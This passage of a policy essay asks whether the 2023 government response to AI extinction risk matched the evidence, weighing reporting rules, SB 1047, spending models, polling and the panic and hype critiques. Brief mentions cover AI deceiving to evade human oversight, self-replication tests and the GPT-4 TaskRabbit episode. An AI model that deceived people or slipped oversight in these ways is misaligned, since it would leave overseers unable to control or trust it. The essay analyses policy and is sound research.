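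Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right about the precision of the numbers, and the survey's inconsistent answers support them. Their title suggests a more sweeping conclusion than they reach. They recommend policies that would help across a wide range of possible risk levels, including a negligible one, and want governments to respond faster to new evidence.

### How much the evidence justified

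Much of what governments did in 2023 passes that test in principle. A public body that checks whether models can help with cyberattacks or weapons is useful even if extinction is impossible, and it produces the evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor say is missing. Even the sceptical forecasters wanted more money for the problem. In Grace's survey, 70% of researchers thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority. This kind of attention was justified on the evidence of the time, and would have been justified a year or two earlier.

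The evidence for binding rules was much weaker. A law has to specify what developers must do, and in 2023 nobody could show which requirements would make a catastrophe less likely. Researchers also disagreed about whether AI progress should be faster or slower, so a parliament that slowed it by law could not have claimed the field's support. When Grace's team asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower than the current speed, 38% chose faster and 27% chose no change.

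The evidence available in 2023 could support requiring developers to tell a government about their largest training runs and share their test results. Developers would lose some time and privacy but could still build what they liked, and officials would learn something whichever forecasters were right. The evidence was too weak to support a licensing system or the six-month moratorium that the Future of Life Institute had proposed, since both would have stopped lawful work based on a disputed guess.

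Narayanan and Kapoor concede that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late to be useful. Governments could have prepared for that by drafting stricter rules and agreeing in advance which test results would bring them into force, much as Neustadt and Fineberg would have kept the swine flu vaccine stockpiled until there was a second outbreak.

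## Measuring what the 2023 policies required and cost

Whether governments went further than the evidence of 2023 allowed depends on what they signed, ordered and proposed.

Five texts contain most of the disputed policies. In July 2023 seven American companies made the promises in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a licensing law in a short outline, reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). Biden's order of 30 October, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. The Bletchley Declaration followed two days later. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, came later but grew out of the same concerns.

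| Text | Legal force | Whom it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments, July 2023 | None | Seven companies, mostly for models stronger than any then released |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | None; an outline for a future law | Developers of models such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Binding on federal agencies, and on some companies through a duty to report | Agencies, developers of very large models and owners of very large computing clusters |
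| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | None; a political agreement | 28 countries and the European Union |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Would have been state law, but the governor vetoed it | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train |

The duties in each text are better evidence of what its drafters had in mind than the absence of the words "extinction" and "existential", which is weak evidence. Neither word appears in the commitments, the framework, the order or the declaration, or in the findings and definitions of SB 1047. But in June 2024 members of the California Assembly received an analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which opens with a letter from employees of frontier AI companies warning of "human extinction".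 Biden's order also covers models that could evade "human control or oversight" by deception, which is a step in most stories about AI taking over.

### How much of each text concerned extreme risk

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the July commitments, according to ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). Meta took part although none of its leaders had signed the extinction statement two months earlier. Three of the eight commitments mainly concern extreme risk: testing models before release, sharing information about dangerous abilities, and protecting model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The companies agreed to test whether a model could copy itself, help someone make weapons or break into computers, but also whether it was biased. Their other promises included marking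 AI-generated images, studying discrimination and using AI against cancer and climate change.

The pledges about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4 and its competitors, so the companies did not have to change anything they were already selling. Nobody could fine them for breaking a pledge. The White House described the commitments as only a first step towards binding obligations.

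Blumenthal and Hawley wanted much more, starting with a requirement that developers of models like GPT-4 register with an independent body, which could audit companies seeking a licence. To get a licence, a developer would need programmes for managing risks, testing models before release, controlling data and reporting harmful incidents. People could sue AI companies for breaches of privacy and civil rights. The senators also wanted export controls against China and Russia, warnings when a machine makes an important decision about someone, and strict limits on AI products for children.

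This was the strictest federal proposal, yet the harms the senators named were mostly present ones, such as fake sexual images of real people, child abuse material and election interference. The evidence on extinction also could not support a rule like licensing models of GPT-4's class. If the proposal was excessive, fear of extinction is at most a small part of the reason. The proposal remained an outline in 2023. The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (2023) describes it as a set of principles for "upcoming legislative efforts".

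About half of the Bletchley Declaration deals with frontier AI, and only one sentence mentions catastrophe. The signatories thought such harm might come from deliberate misuse or from systems that do not do what people intend, and they worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Earlier paragraphs call fairness, privacy, bias and deceptive content "critically important". The signatories resolved to support a scientific research network and to meet again in 2024. They encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous abilities, but placed no duty on them. They also accepted that countries would regulate differently and should consider the value of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach.

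Biden's order was much longer and less concentrated on frontier models. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) counted 150 separate requirements in the order. Only 23 of them, or 15%, concerned safety standards, critical infrastructure, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Even that figure overstates the attention to extreme risk, because the category also covers protecting a power grid from ordinary software failures. Another 21 were about hiring AI specialists into government. Biden also told officials to deal with visas for foreign researchers, discrimination by landlords' screening software, veterans' healthcare and unwanted automated phone calls.

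The parts about weapons mostly called for studies and standards. The Department of Homeland Security had to assess whether AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction. White House science officials had to write a framework encouraging companies that make synthetic DNA to check who their customers were and what they ordered. Agencies that fund biology would then require researchers to buy only from companies that followed the framework. Such checks are useful against anyone trying to make a pathogen, with or without AI.

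SB 1047 was the only one of the five devoted almost entirely to severe harm. It defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction, or as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The definition also covered harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. These events are grave but far smaller than extinction, and a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage and killed nobody would have counted.

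California's SB 1047 would have required developers to protect a model against hackers, have a way to shut it down, and write a safety plan with tests before training it. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and from 2026 they would have had to pay for an independent audit every year. They would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The state's attorney general could have sued developers who disobeyed. The governor vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, so no company had to comply.

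### The duty to report large models

Of the five texts, only Biden's order placed a legal duty on AI companies that took effect. Until the Commerce Department set its own test, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, such as additions and multiplications. This compute threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences.

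Anyone with a computing cluster able to perform at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report the cluster and its location. At its theoretical maximum speed, the smallest such cluster would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the 10^26-operation threshold for models. Real training runs are less efficient, so they would take longer.

Developers above the threshold had to tell the government what they were training or planning to train, who held the model weights and how they protected those weights. They also had to report the results of "red-team" tests, in which people try to make a system do harm. But developers did not need permission to train a model, and this reporting duty gave officials no power to stop them from releasing one.

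Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents demand information from industries that matter to national defence. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department said it wanted the reports to learn whether American arms makers would have enough good models, whether those models were reliable, and whether hackers could tamper with them. It also wanted to prepare for enemies or terrorists who might use AI to develop weapons. It added that the information could show whether the government should "stimulate development" of these models, a reason that a government trying to slow the technology down probably would not have given.

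The Commerce Department sent companies a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024. Under the rule it proposed that September, companies would report every three months on their plans for the next six months, then answer officials' questions within 30 days. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all well-resourced technology companies. It estimated that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year complying.

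If 15 companies shared those hours equally, each would spend about 333 hours a year on the reports, or roughly two months of one employee's time. At $200 an hour, a generous assumption, the whole industry would pay $1 million a year and each company about $67,000. Each company's share would be about a thousandth of the rumoured $60 million cost of training GPT-4.

Commerce had some incentive to estimate low, and its figures leave out the biological models, which it planned to cover in a separate survey. The lower threshold for those models could have applied to smaller organisations, since the rule counted universities and research centres as companies. But even if the estimate were ten times too low, the reports would have cost the industry only $10 million a year.

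Some critics objected to the threshold itself, including Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar 2024). The difficulty is that computation measures how much work went into a model, not how dangerous it is. Better methods could produce a dangerous model with less computation than a harmless one needs. But before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use, while nobody can yet test what the model will do.

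How much this flaw matters depends on what happens to models above the threshold. A ban would force a company to give up a harmless model, while a reporting rule takes only some staff time. Commerce noted that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" in September 2024, so the order served mainly to give the government early warning about future models.

### How much the risk might justify spending

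The first large public budget was Britain's £100 million for its taskforce on frontier models, which became the AI Safety Institute. This was about £1.50 for each of the country's 67 million people. Biden's order provided no money. Agencies had to carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations", so either Congress would have to fund the work or agencies would have to use existing staff.

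Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, used the method that American agencies apply to pollution and road safety, which values an average life at about $10 million. By that standard, sparing someone a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's economic output per person in the United States (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, this comes to $5,000 per person a year, or somewhat more than 5% of gross domestic product (GDP). The calculation gives no weight to future generations, so it doesn't depend on any unusual moral theory.

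Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up economic activity worth about 4% of GDP to reduce a roughly 0.3% risk of death. He concedes that 4% was not clearly the right amount, so the comparison shows only that a society will make sacrifices of this size.

The $100,000 is also the value of removing the entire risk. If 5% of GDP a year removed only a tenth of it, the country would be paying about ten times too much. Jones therefore built a model in which the best budget depends on the size of the risk, the value of life and how effectively spending reduces the risk. A rough version multiplies three numbers. The first is 0.01, because he assumes that spending 1% more would cut the risk by at least 0.01% of its current level. The second is the 1% risk. The third is 180, because a $10 million life is worth about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year.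 The product is 1.8% of GDP (0.01 × 0.01 × 180).

The full model's central case has a 1% risk of extinction at the end of a decade. It assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones calculates that the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. When he draws the main assumptions at random from wide ranges, the best budget averages above 8% of GDP, and most cases justify at least 1%. The exceptions mainly combine a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it.

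The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with Jones's own figures. Spending that share of GDP for ten years would cost about 1.6 years of GDP, more than twice the 0.6 years at which he values eliminating the removable half of the risk. The January 2025 draft appears to count ten years of benefits but only one year of costs. If both were counted over ten years, the first dollar would return only about 40 cents, and the best budget in the central case would be zero. Any spending would be worthwhile only if the risk within the decade were above roughly 2.4%. The median AI expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the risk at 3% for the whole period to 2100.

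This correction weakens the case for spending several per cent of GDP, but it has little bearing on a small programme. In Jones's model, the first dollars spent are only slightly more effective than later ones. In practice, a government can start with whatever looks most useful. The British government had hardly any staff who could examine a frontier model before its taskforce began hiring in 2023, and the first few such people may achieve far more per pound than those added much later in a large programme.

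Actual budgets were far below Jones's range. Even 1% of GDP would be about $850 a year for each American, while Britain's initial £100 million came to about £1.50 per person, hundreds of times less even allowing for lower British incomes. Jones's figure covers all of a society's spending on the problem, including by companies and charities, so public budgets are only part of the comparison. Still, anyone who accepts his conclusions must think that governments spent far too little, though those who reject them can still ask whether £100 million was too much.

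### What £100 million would have to achieve

Suppose a British minister counts only British lives and values each of the 67 million at £2 million, for a total of £134 trillion. A £100 million programme is then worth its cost if it lowers the chance of everyone in Britain dying by about 0.75 in a million (£100 million ÷ £134 trillion). That reduction would save 50 lives on average, as many as the same money would save if spent on other programmes at £2 million per life.

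How ambitious that is depends on how large the risk was to begin with.

| Risk of extinction without the programme | Share of the risk it must remove |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1 part in 67,000 |
| 0.38% (the median superforecaster's figure) | 1 part in 5,100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 part in 134 |
| 1 in a million | About three-quarters |

The test is far too easy to pass. At any risk near the forecasters' estimates, it seems to require very little success from the programme. It also assumes that the money reduces the risk at all, and nobody could ever measure a change of one in a million. An official seeking £100 million for almost anything distantly linked to extinction could claim such an effect, and no one could disprove it. The programme might even raise the risk, for example if a government laboratory's approval gave a company false confidence in a dangerous model.

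A minister can make the claim harder to fake by asking how the programme would prevent a disaster. For a testing institute, the tests would have to reveal the danger, someone would have to act on the result, and the action would have to work. If the risk is the superforecasters' 0.38% and each step has a 10% chance of success, the programme would cut the risk by 3.8 in a million (0.0038 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), about five times the reduction it needs. With a 5% chance at each step, the reduction is just under 0.5 in a million, which is too small. The 10% and 5% are invented, but people can argue about them and improve them with evidence, such as whether a developer has ever delayed a model because of an outside test.

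The institute could also have been worth its cost without preventing extinction. SB 1047 counted $500 million of damage from a cyberattack as a critical harm. The institute's £100 million budget was about $125 million at 2023 exchange rates, so preventing one such attack would have saved four times that amount. A one-in-four chance of preventing one would have been enough to break even on average. This is a firmer argument for the spending than any calculation about extinction, because companies and governments already suffer cyberattacks and can judge whether the tests help.

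### Costs outside the budgets

Public accounts do not show what a rule discourages people from doing. Many critics worried about the effect on open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and change. These developers cannot recall downloaded copies or supervise the people who use them, so they might be unable to meet duties that a company like OpenAI could.

Biden's order did very little to restrict open-weight models. It described both "substantial benefits to innovation" and security risks from open weights, and required the Commerce Department to consult the public and report back. A developer of an open model above the reporting threshold had to file the same reports as anyone else, but it could still publish the weights.

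SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers to take reasonable care that other people's modified versions of their models did not cause critical harm. Developers would have had to test for this before release, although they could not have foreseen everything that users would try. The bill's shutdown rule would have been a lighter burden because it covered only the copies a developer controlled, so developers would not have had to switch off a model on a stranger's computer.

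The bill limited that burden. Anyone who spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to retrain a model would have become its responsible developer. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Still, a cautious company might have kept its weights private rather than test the meaning of "reasonable care" in court. That would have hurt researchers and small businesses that build on open models, but because the bill was vetoed, nobody knows how much.

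Small developers were less likely to be affected by either text. The Commerce Department certified that its rule would have no significant effect on them, since they could rarely afford enough computing power to reach its threshold. It expected more companies to cross the threshold as AI advanced, although it could raise the threshold in response. California's bill covered a newly trained model only if it also cost more than $100 million to train, so cheaper computing alone would not bring small developers under the bill. Commerce's rule defined a small business as one with at most $47 million in annual revenue, so one such training run would have cost more than two years of its revenue.

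The Blumenthal–Hawley framework had no such threshold. A start-up selling facial recognition software might have needed a licence, and audits and lawyers would have taken up a much larger share of its budget than of Google's. The complaint about small firms is strong against this framework, but the framework never became law.

Reporting also created a security risk, because the government would hold details of unreleased models and how companies protected them. The Commerce Department called this information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. The law required officials to keep it confidential, but anyone who broke into the government's files would have learned about several companies at once.

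The most widespread burden was on officials' time. Stanford HAI found that Biden's order gave lead responsibility for tasks to more than 50 federal bodies. About 72% of the requirements had deadlines, almost all within a year. Many agencies seem to have added this work to existing jobs. Wang and Suzgun's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* found that 65% of agencies made no specific request for AI funding in their 2025 budgets, though it notes that budget uncertainty may explain some of this. Those that did requested an average of $270,000 for the office of their chief AI officer, a post the order required. The Defense Department was an exception, requesting $435 million.

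Most of this effort had nothing to do with extinction, because the order covered many other subjects. But its safety requirements more often had deadlines than those on present harms. The Stanford researchers found that 90% of the safety requirements had a fixed date, compared with 64% for civil rights and 50% each for workers and privacy. Their earlier research on AI orders had found that agencies were considerably more likely to carry out tasks with deadlines, so an overstretched department would have had some reason to put safety first.

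The difference in deadlines is some evidence that extreme risks took priority, but it could also reflect the kind of work involved, since enforcing civil rights law is continuous and a report on biological weapons has an end date. Nor does it show that any official stopped working on discrimination or fraud to write about frontier models. To show that the 2023 focus on extreme risks harmed people in this way, a critic would need to identify an investigation that an agency dropped or staff that it moved.

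## Testing the claim of panic

Those who call the 2023 turn a panic, as Spiked did, claim that fear spread further than the evidence warranted and that governments gave in to it. This could be true even though the policies were cheap and mostly voluntary, since a frightened government may still do very little. Testing the claim requires an account of how unwarranted fear spreads.

### Availability cascades

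In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) give the best-known account of why Americans sometimes demand expensive action against a minor danger while neglecting larger ones. They blame availability cascades, in which a belief spreads because repetition makes it seem more plausible and makes dissent riskier.

A cascade usually starts with a vivid event. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, so constant news reports make the danger seem more common. Few people can check the evidence themselves, so they take other people's alarm as a sign that something is wrong, and their own alarm then helps to convince others. Some doubters keep quiet or pretend to agree because they don't want to seem stupid or callous, which makes the alarm look better founded than it is. Campaigners add to the alarm by publicising the most frightening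 cases, and officials come under pressure to regulate.

One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples is Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples. About 1% of it was UDMH, which can cause cancer. In January 1989 Uniroyal, which made Alar, was halfway through a two-year study and had found more tumours in rodents that received high doses of UDMH. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, calculated from these early results that one in 4,200 exposed preschool children would develop cancer. The television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast the claim in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. The actress Meryl Streep founded a campaign group. One caller asked officials whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump, and many schools stopped serving apples.

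The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the risk at one in 111,000, and later at one in 250,000, about a sixtieth of the campaigners' figure. But demand for apples had already collapsed. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months, and Uniroyal stopped selling Alar in the United States. Officials had found it hard to urge patience because nobody wanted to seem soft on a danger to children.

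Kuran and Sunstein think that cascades can be beneficial. Campaigners can use them to overcome apathy about a serious problem and to help people who already worry about it speak up. If society treats anyone who warns about global warming as a fanatic, for example, people who privately agree will stay silent until someone breaks the taboo. The same social pressure can make people complacent about a real danger. Finding a cascade in 2023 would therefore show how the fear spread, but not that it was mistaken.

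If a cascade drove the 2023 turn, public fear of extinction should have risen with press coverage, even when people had learned nothing new about AI. Sceptics should have hidden their doubts, and ministers should have acted under pressure from frightened voters. Policies fading once attention moved on would be a weaker sign, because policies adopted during a cascade can last. Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a waste dump in New York State that caused a national scare in the late 1970s. Congress responded with a clean-up programme for such sites, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion to it.

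### Press coverage and public fear

The media did publish a lot of alarming coverage. A blogger at the University of Nottingham searched a news database on 8 June 2023 and found more than 2,000 articles on AI as an existential risk. According to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, TIME put "The End of Humanity" on its cover that month, and strict AI bills followed soon after.

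Extinction did not dominate reporting on AI, however. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares coverage in many countries and finds that the press gave most attention to social, economic and environmental risks. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil up to September 2023, which found more nuance than the usual complaints about hype suggest. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes AI coverage in general as positive and led by industry, although some of its evidence is from 2018.

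Public opinion did change sharply in 2023. The Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked Americans how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, 38% were more concerned than excited, almost the same as a year earlier. By August 2023, 52% were.

A cascade could have caused that jump, but so could ordinary learning. Millions of people had tried a chatbot by then, and Kuran and Sunstein do not call it a cascade when many people notice a danger independently. Pew's question also covers every kind of worry about AI, including lost jobs and fraud.

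YouGov polling provides a better measure. In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". It repeated the question in November (YouGov, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023) and several times after that. MarketingProfs reported the late 2024 result, and YouGov (2025) published the next two.

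| Date of poll | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The first poll came after ChatGPT and the pause letter, so the polls can't show whether these events frightened people. The extinction statement, the TIME cover and the Bletchley summit all came between the first and second polls. Concern did not rise over that period, although it should have if repetition was spreading the fear.

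Many of the people who told YouGov they were concerned may not have been very frightened. In a second April poll, AI came fifth among nine possible causes of extinction, well behind nuclear weapons and world war. A quarter of respondents were concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity. More people were concerned about AI ending the human race (46%) than about the human race ending at all (43%), which is inconsistent. YouGov attributes this to people being more likely to report concern when a cause is named.

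### Whether doubters kept quiet

Doubters were easy to find in 2023. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, repeatedly dismissed the extinction warnings in public. He had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. Even Sunak publicly acknowledged that some experts doubted the danger. During the Alar scare, by contrast, officials had good reason to fear that urging calm would damage their reputations.

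Kuran and Sunstein recommend anonymous polls for finding hidden doubts. In Grace's surveys, where AI researchers did not have to defend their answers publicly, the median estimate of the risk was the same before and after ChatGPT's release. This gives no sign that publicity had made researchers more worried.

If the Center for AI Safety was right, any people who kept quiet before 2023 were the ones worried about AI, and its one-sentence statement resembles Kuran and Sunstein's global warming example, in which campaigners help people say what they already believe. But silence is hard to measure, and some civil servants or employees of AI companies may have hidden their doubts in 2023 without leaving a trace.

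### Whether the public pushed governments

Most Americans polled supported tougher action than any government took. In April 2023, YouGov tested three wordings of a question about a six-month pause on some AI development. Support ranged from 57% to 61%, and opposition from 19% to 22%. Leaders trying to calm a frightened public could have adopted this popular measure, but none did.

They could ignore it because few voters cared much about the subject. In The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Among those who thought extinction likely, more than nine in ten left AI out of their top two.

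*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) looked for messages that would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. It surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the messages and chose the most and the least compelling. Each respondent therefore saw messages on each theme ten times on average.

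Messages about jobs and children did best, and existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and came only fourth among people aged 18 to 24, who were more receptive. Trippenbach's team also found in Google-style search data that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout, despite the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit.

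The team consider the extinction risk real, so they were not trying to belittle it, although they did want campaigners to focus on everyday harms. Their test compared messages with one another two years after Bletchley, so it can't show how frightened people were in 2023. But the test, the searches and the polls together make it very unlikely that frightened voters rushed the government into acting. That conclusion also fits Gill's remark at the time that an AI summit would hardly win votes.

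The policies also did not fade because the public had calmed down. Concern about extinction was near its lowest when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but it was back to 43% by June, while the policy retreat continued. Pew's broader measure of concern stayed between 50% and 52% from 2024 to 2026.

### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

The most famous evidence of panic in Washington is a story about Biden watching a Tom Cruise film. In *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*, an Associated Press report, Boak and O'Brien (2023) wrote that Biden relaxed one weekend at Camp David by watching *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and said that if Biden had not already been concerned, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

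Two days later Fortune (2023) wrote that the rogue AI had "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. In *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, the political scientist Drezner collected similar headlines, including one suggesting that Biden had only started to take AI seriously after seeing the film. The articles under these headlines added nothing about the order to the original report. Drezner judged the film's part in the order "modest at best".

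The original report supports him. Biden's science advisers and his Cabinet had each discussed AI at two meetings, and he had questioned executives and campaigners at several others. Reed said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software imitate a voice from a three-second recording. Boak and O'Brien link those fakes directly to his decision to prioritise labels for AI-generated content. Biden also believed that the government had acted too late on social media, which helps to explain why he told his staff they could not move at a "normal government pace".

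The film may have made the danger more vivid to him, as Kuran and Sunstein would expect. But the clearest cascade here is among journalists, who repeated one another's story until they were presenting the film as the origin of a 36-page executive order.

### The "tech panic" argument

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, offered a different theory of panic in May 2023. *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, by Grady and Castro, argues that fear of a new technology follows a predictable course. At first few people know about the technology. Then campaigners, threatened industries and journalists spread alarm, and politicians repeat it. As the public gradually becomes familiar with the technology, people see that the worst fears were wrong, and the campaigners move on to a newer technology.

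Their examples come from books, recorded music and film. In 1927 a physician blamed jazz for tooth decay. In 1916 Britain's home secretary, Herbert Samuel, said films were to a considerable extent responsible for a rise in juvenile crime. By 1932, when he was home secretary again, the Home Office thought cinemas prevented more crime than they caused.

Grady and Castro accept that some fears were reasonable, such as composers' worries about unauthorised recordings, and their argument does not require every fear to have been foolish. The strongest version of their argument is that alarm is least reliable when a technology has just begun to spread, because few people understand it and many gain from exaggerating. Rules written that early will probably target the wrong harms, while a government that waits can see which problems are real.

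Critics who alleged panic had good examples from 2023. Senator Christopher Murphy claimed that ChatGPT had taught itself advanced chemistry. According to one headline, AI would affect 80% of American workers' jobs, but researchers had found only that about 80% of workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected. A legislator who relied on such claims would write bad law. This is a good objection to the Blumenthal–Hawley licensing plan, which covered models that had been on sale for only months.

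The comparison with past panics is a much weaker reason to dismiss the extinction risk. Grady and Castro chose three technologies that turned out well. The record would look less reassuring if they had included leaded petrol, which Kuran and Sunstein mention as a highly toxic pollutant that governments rightly banned. Grady and Castro's examples are also all media, and people feared what books and films might do to the morals of readers and audiences. That is a fair comparison for worries about AI-generated propaganda, but not for the fear that an AI would pursue aims of its own, which nobody had about books or films.

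Grady and Castro's prediction that familiarity would calm people has not held up well so far. According to Gallup (2026), the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, as they would expect, but then rose to 39% in 2026. In April 2023, 63% of frequent AI users were worried about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used it. Age may explain some of that gap, since adults under 30 were twice as worried as those over 65. Familiarity does seem to make people more positive about AI in other ways. In June 2025, 51% of weekly users expected it to have a positive effect on society, compared with 26% of all Americans.

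A government also learns little by waiting unless somebody is collecting evidence, so the argument for caution about new rules partly supports Britain's institute and Biden's reporting requirement.

### A cascade among officials and experts

Kuran and Sunstein also describe local cascades, which stay within a smaller group. A cascade among scientists, executives and officials would explain how prime ministers came to discuss extinction while most voters had other priorities. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions mostly decide policy.

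Parts of 2023 fit the claim of panic well. Two weeks after the extinction statement, Heaven remarked in *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* on how many scientists, business leaders and politicians had suddenly spoken up, including a former president of Estonia. The statement contained no evidence and persuaded people through its list of names. Most officials could not judge the technical arguments, so they had to rely on who was worried, as Sunak openly did. Each new signature also made it less embarrassing for the next person to sign.

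Officials may also have wanted what Kuran and Sunstein call "reputational insurance". Someone who privately thinks a danger is remote may still support precautions to avoid blame if it turns out to be real. A £100 million laboratory would be an inexpensive way for a minister with such doubts to get that protection.

But a cascade among experts is a poor explanation for how the warnings began. Kuran and Sunstein expect people with good information of their own to be influenced least by others, and Hinton and Bengio had spent decades in the field. The experts were also responding to new evidence. GPT-4 was plainly more capable than earlier models, and AI researchers expected machines to outperform people much sooner than they had previously forecast.

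British officials also kept describing the danger as possible when they reported it up to ministers, whereas American officials had turned a possible danger from swine flu into a certain one in 1976. Sunak's main speech kept the doubts that his government's published analysis had reported.

A local cascade therefore probably explains the speed of the 2023 policy change better than its content. Britain changed course within ten weeks, and the evidence about AI had not changed that much in that time. The government more likely hurried because the people giving the warning were prominent and it did not want to be the government that ignored them. Internal papers from that spring could show how many officials believed the warnings and how many only wanted to avoid blame.

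## Testing the claim of hype and distraction

Critics who blame hype usually claim both that talk of extinction advertises AI, by implying that it is very powerful, and that it draws attention and regulation away from present harms. Either claim could be true without the other. A warning could impress investors without changing any laws, or take up ministers' time without earning anyone money.

### Extinction as a sales pitch

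Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour applies the term to employees of AI companies who warn about extinction. He thinks they are sincere, but he also thinks their warnings make their work look supremely important and in need of enormous investment.

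Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, similarly argues that the extinction warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". He jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely deal with some work emails, and he points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope for trillion-dollar stock market listings.

This version of the claim doesn't depend on anyone's motives, so proof of sincerity cannot refute it. It implies that danger helps to sell AI, but there is little evidence for that. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, examined more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. Advertisers offered help with book clubs and children's fan letters. Companies therefore seem to prefer reassurance when they advertise to customers, although they may present AI differently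 to investors.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) considered whether warnings of extinction had attracted investment in AI. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion. They found no evidence that the warnings caused the rise, and they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the alarm. Uuk has a stake in the answer because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. But ChatGPT's success gave investors enough reason to take an interest without the warnings.

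The best concrete example of hype is the story of GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker, which OpenAI included in the model's system card, a document describing its training and failures. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), the card left out the prompts and other help that people had given the model. Companies publish these cards voluntarily, and Quanta suggests that a frightening story in one of them is "the best advertising money can't buy". But OpenAI also reported that the model was ineffective at surviving and spreading by itself, a finding that an advertiser would have had good reason to leave out.

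Such hype could have caused an overreaction by leading officials to overestimate the technology, but British officials, at least, published the doubts alongside the warnings.

### From gain to intent

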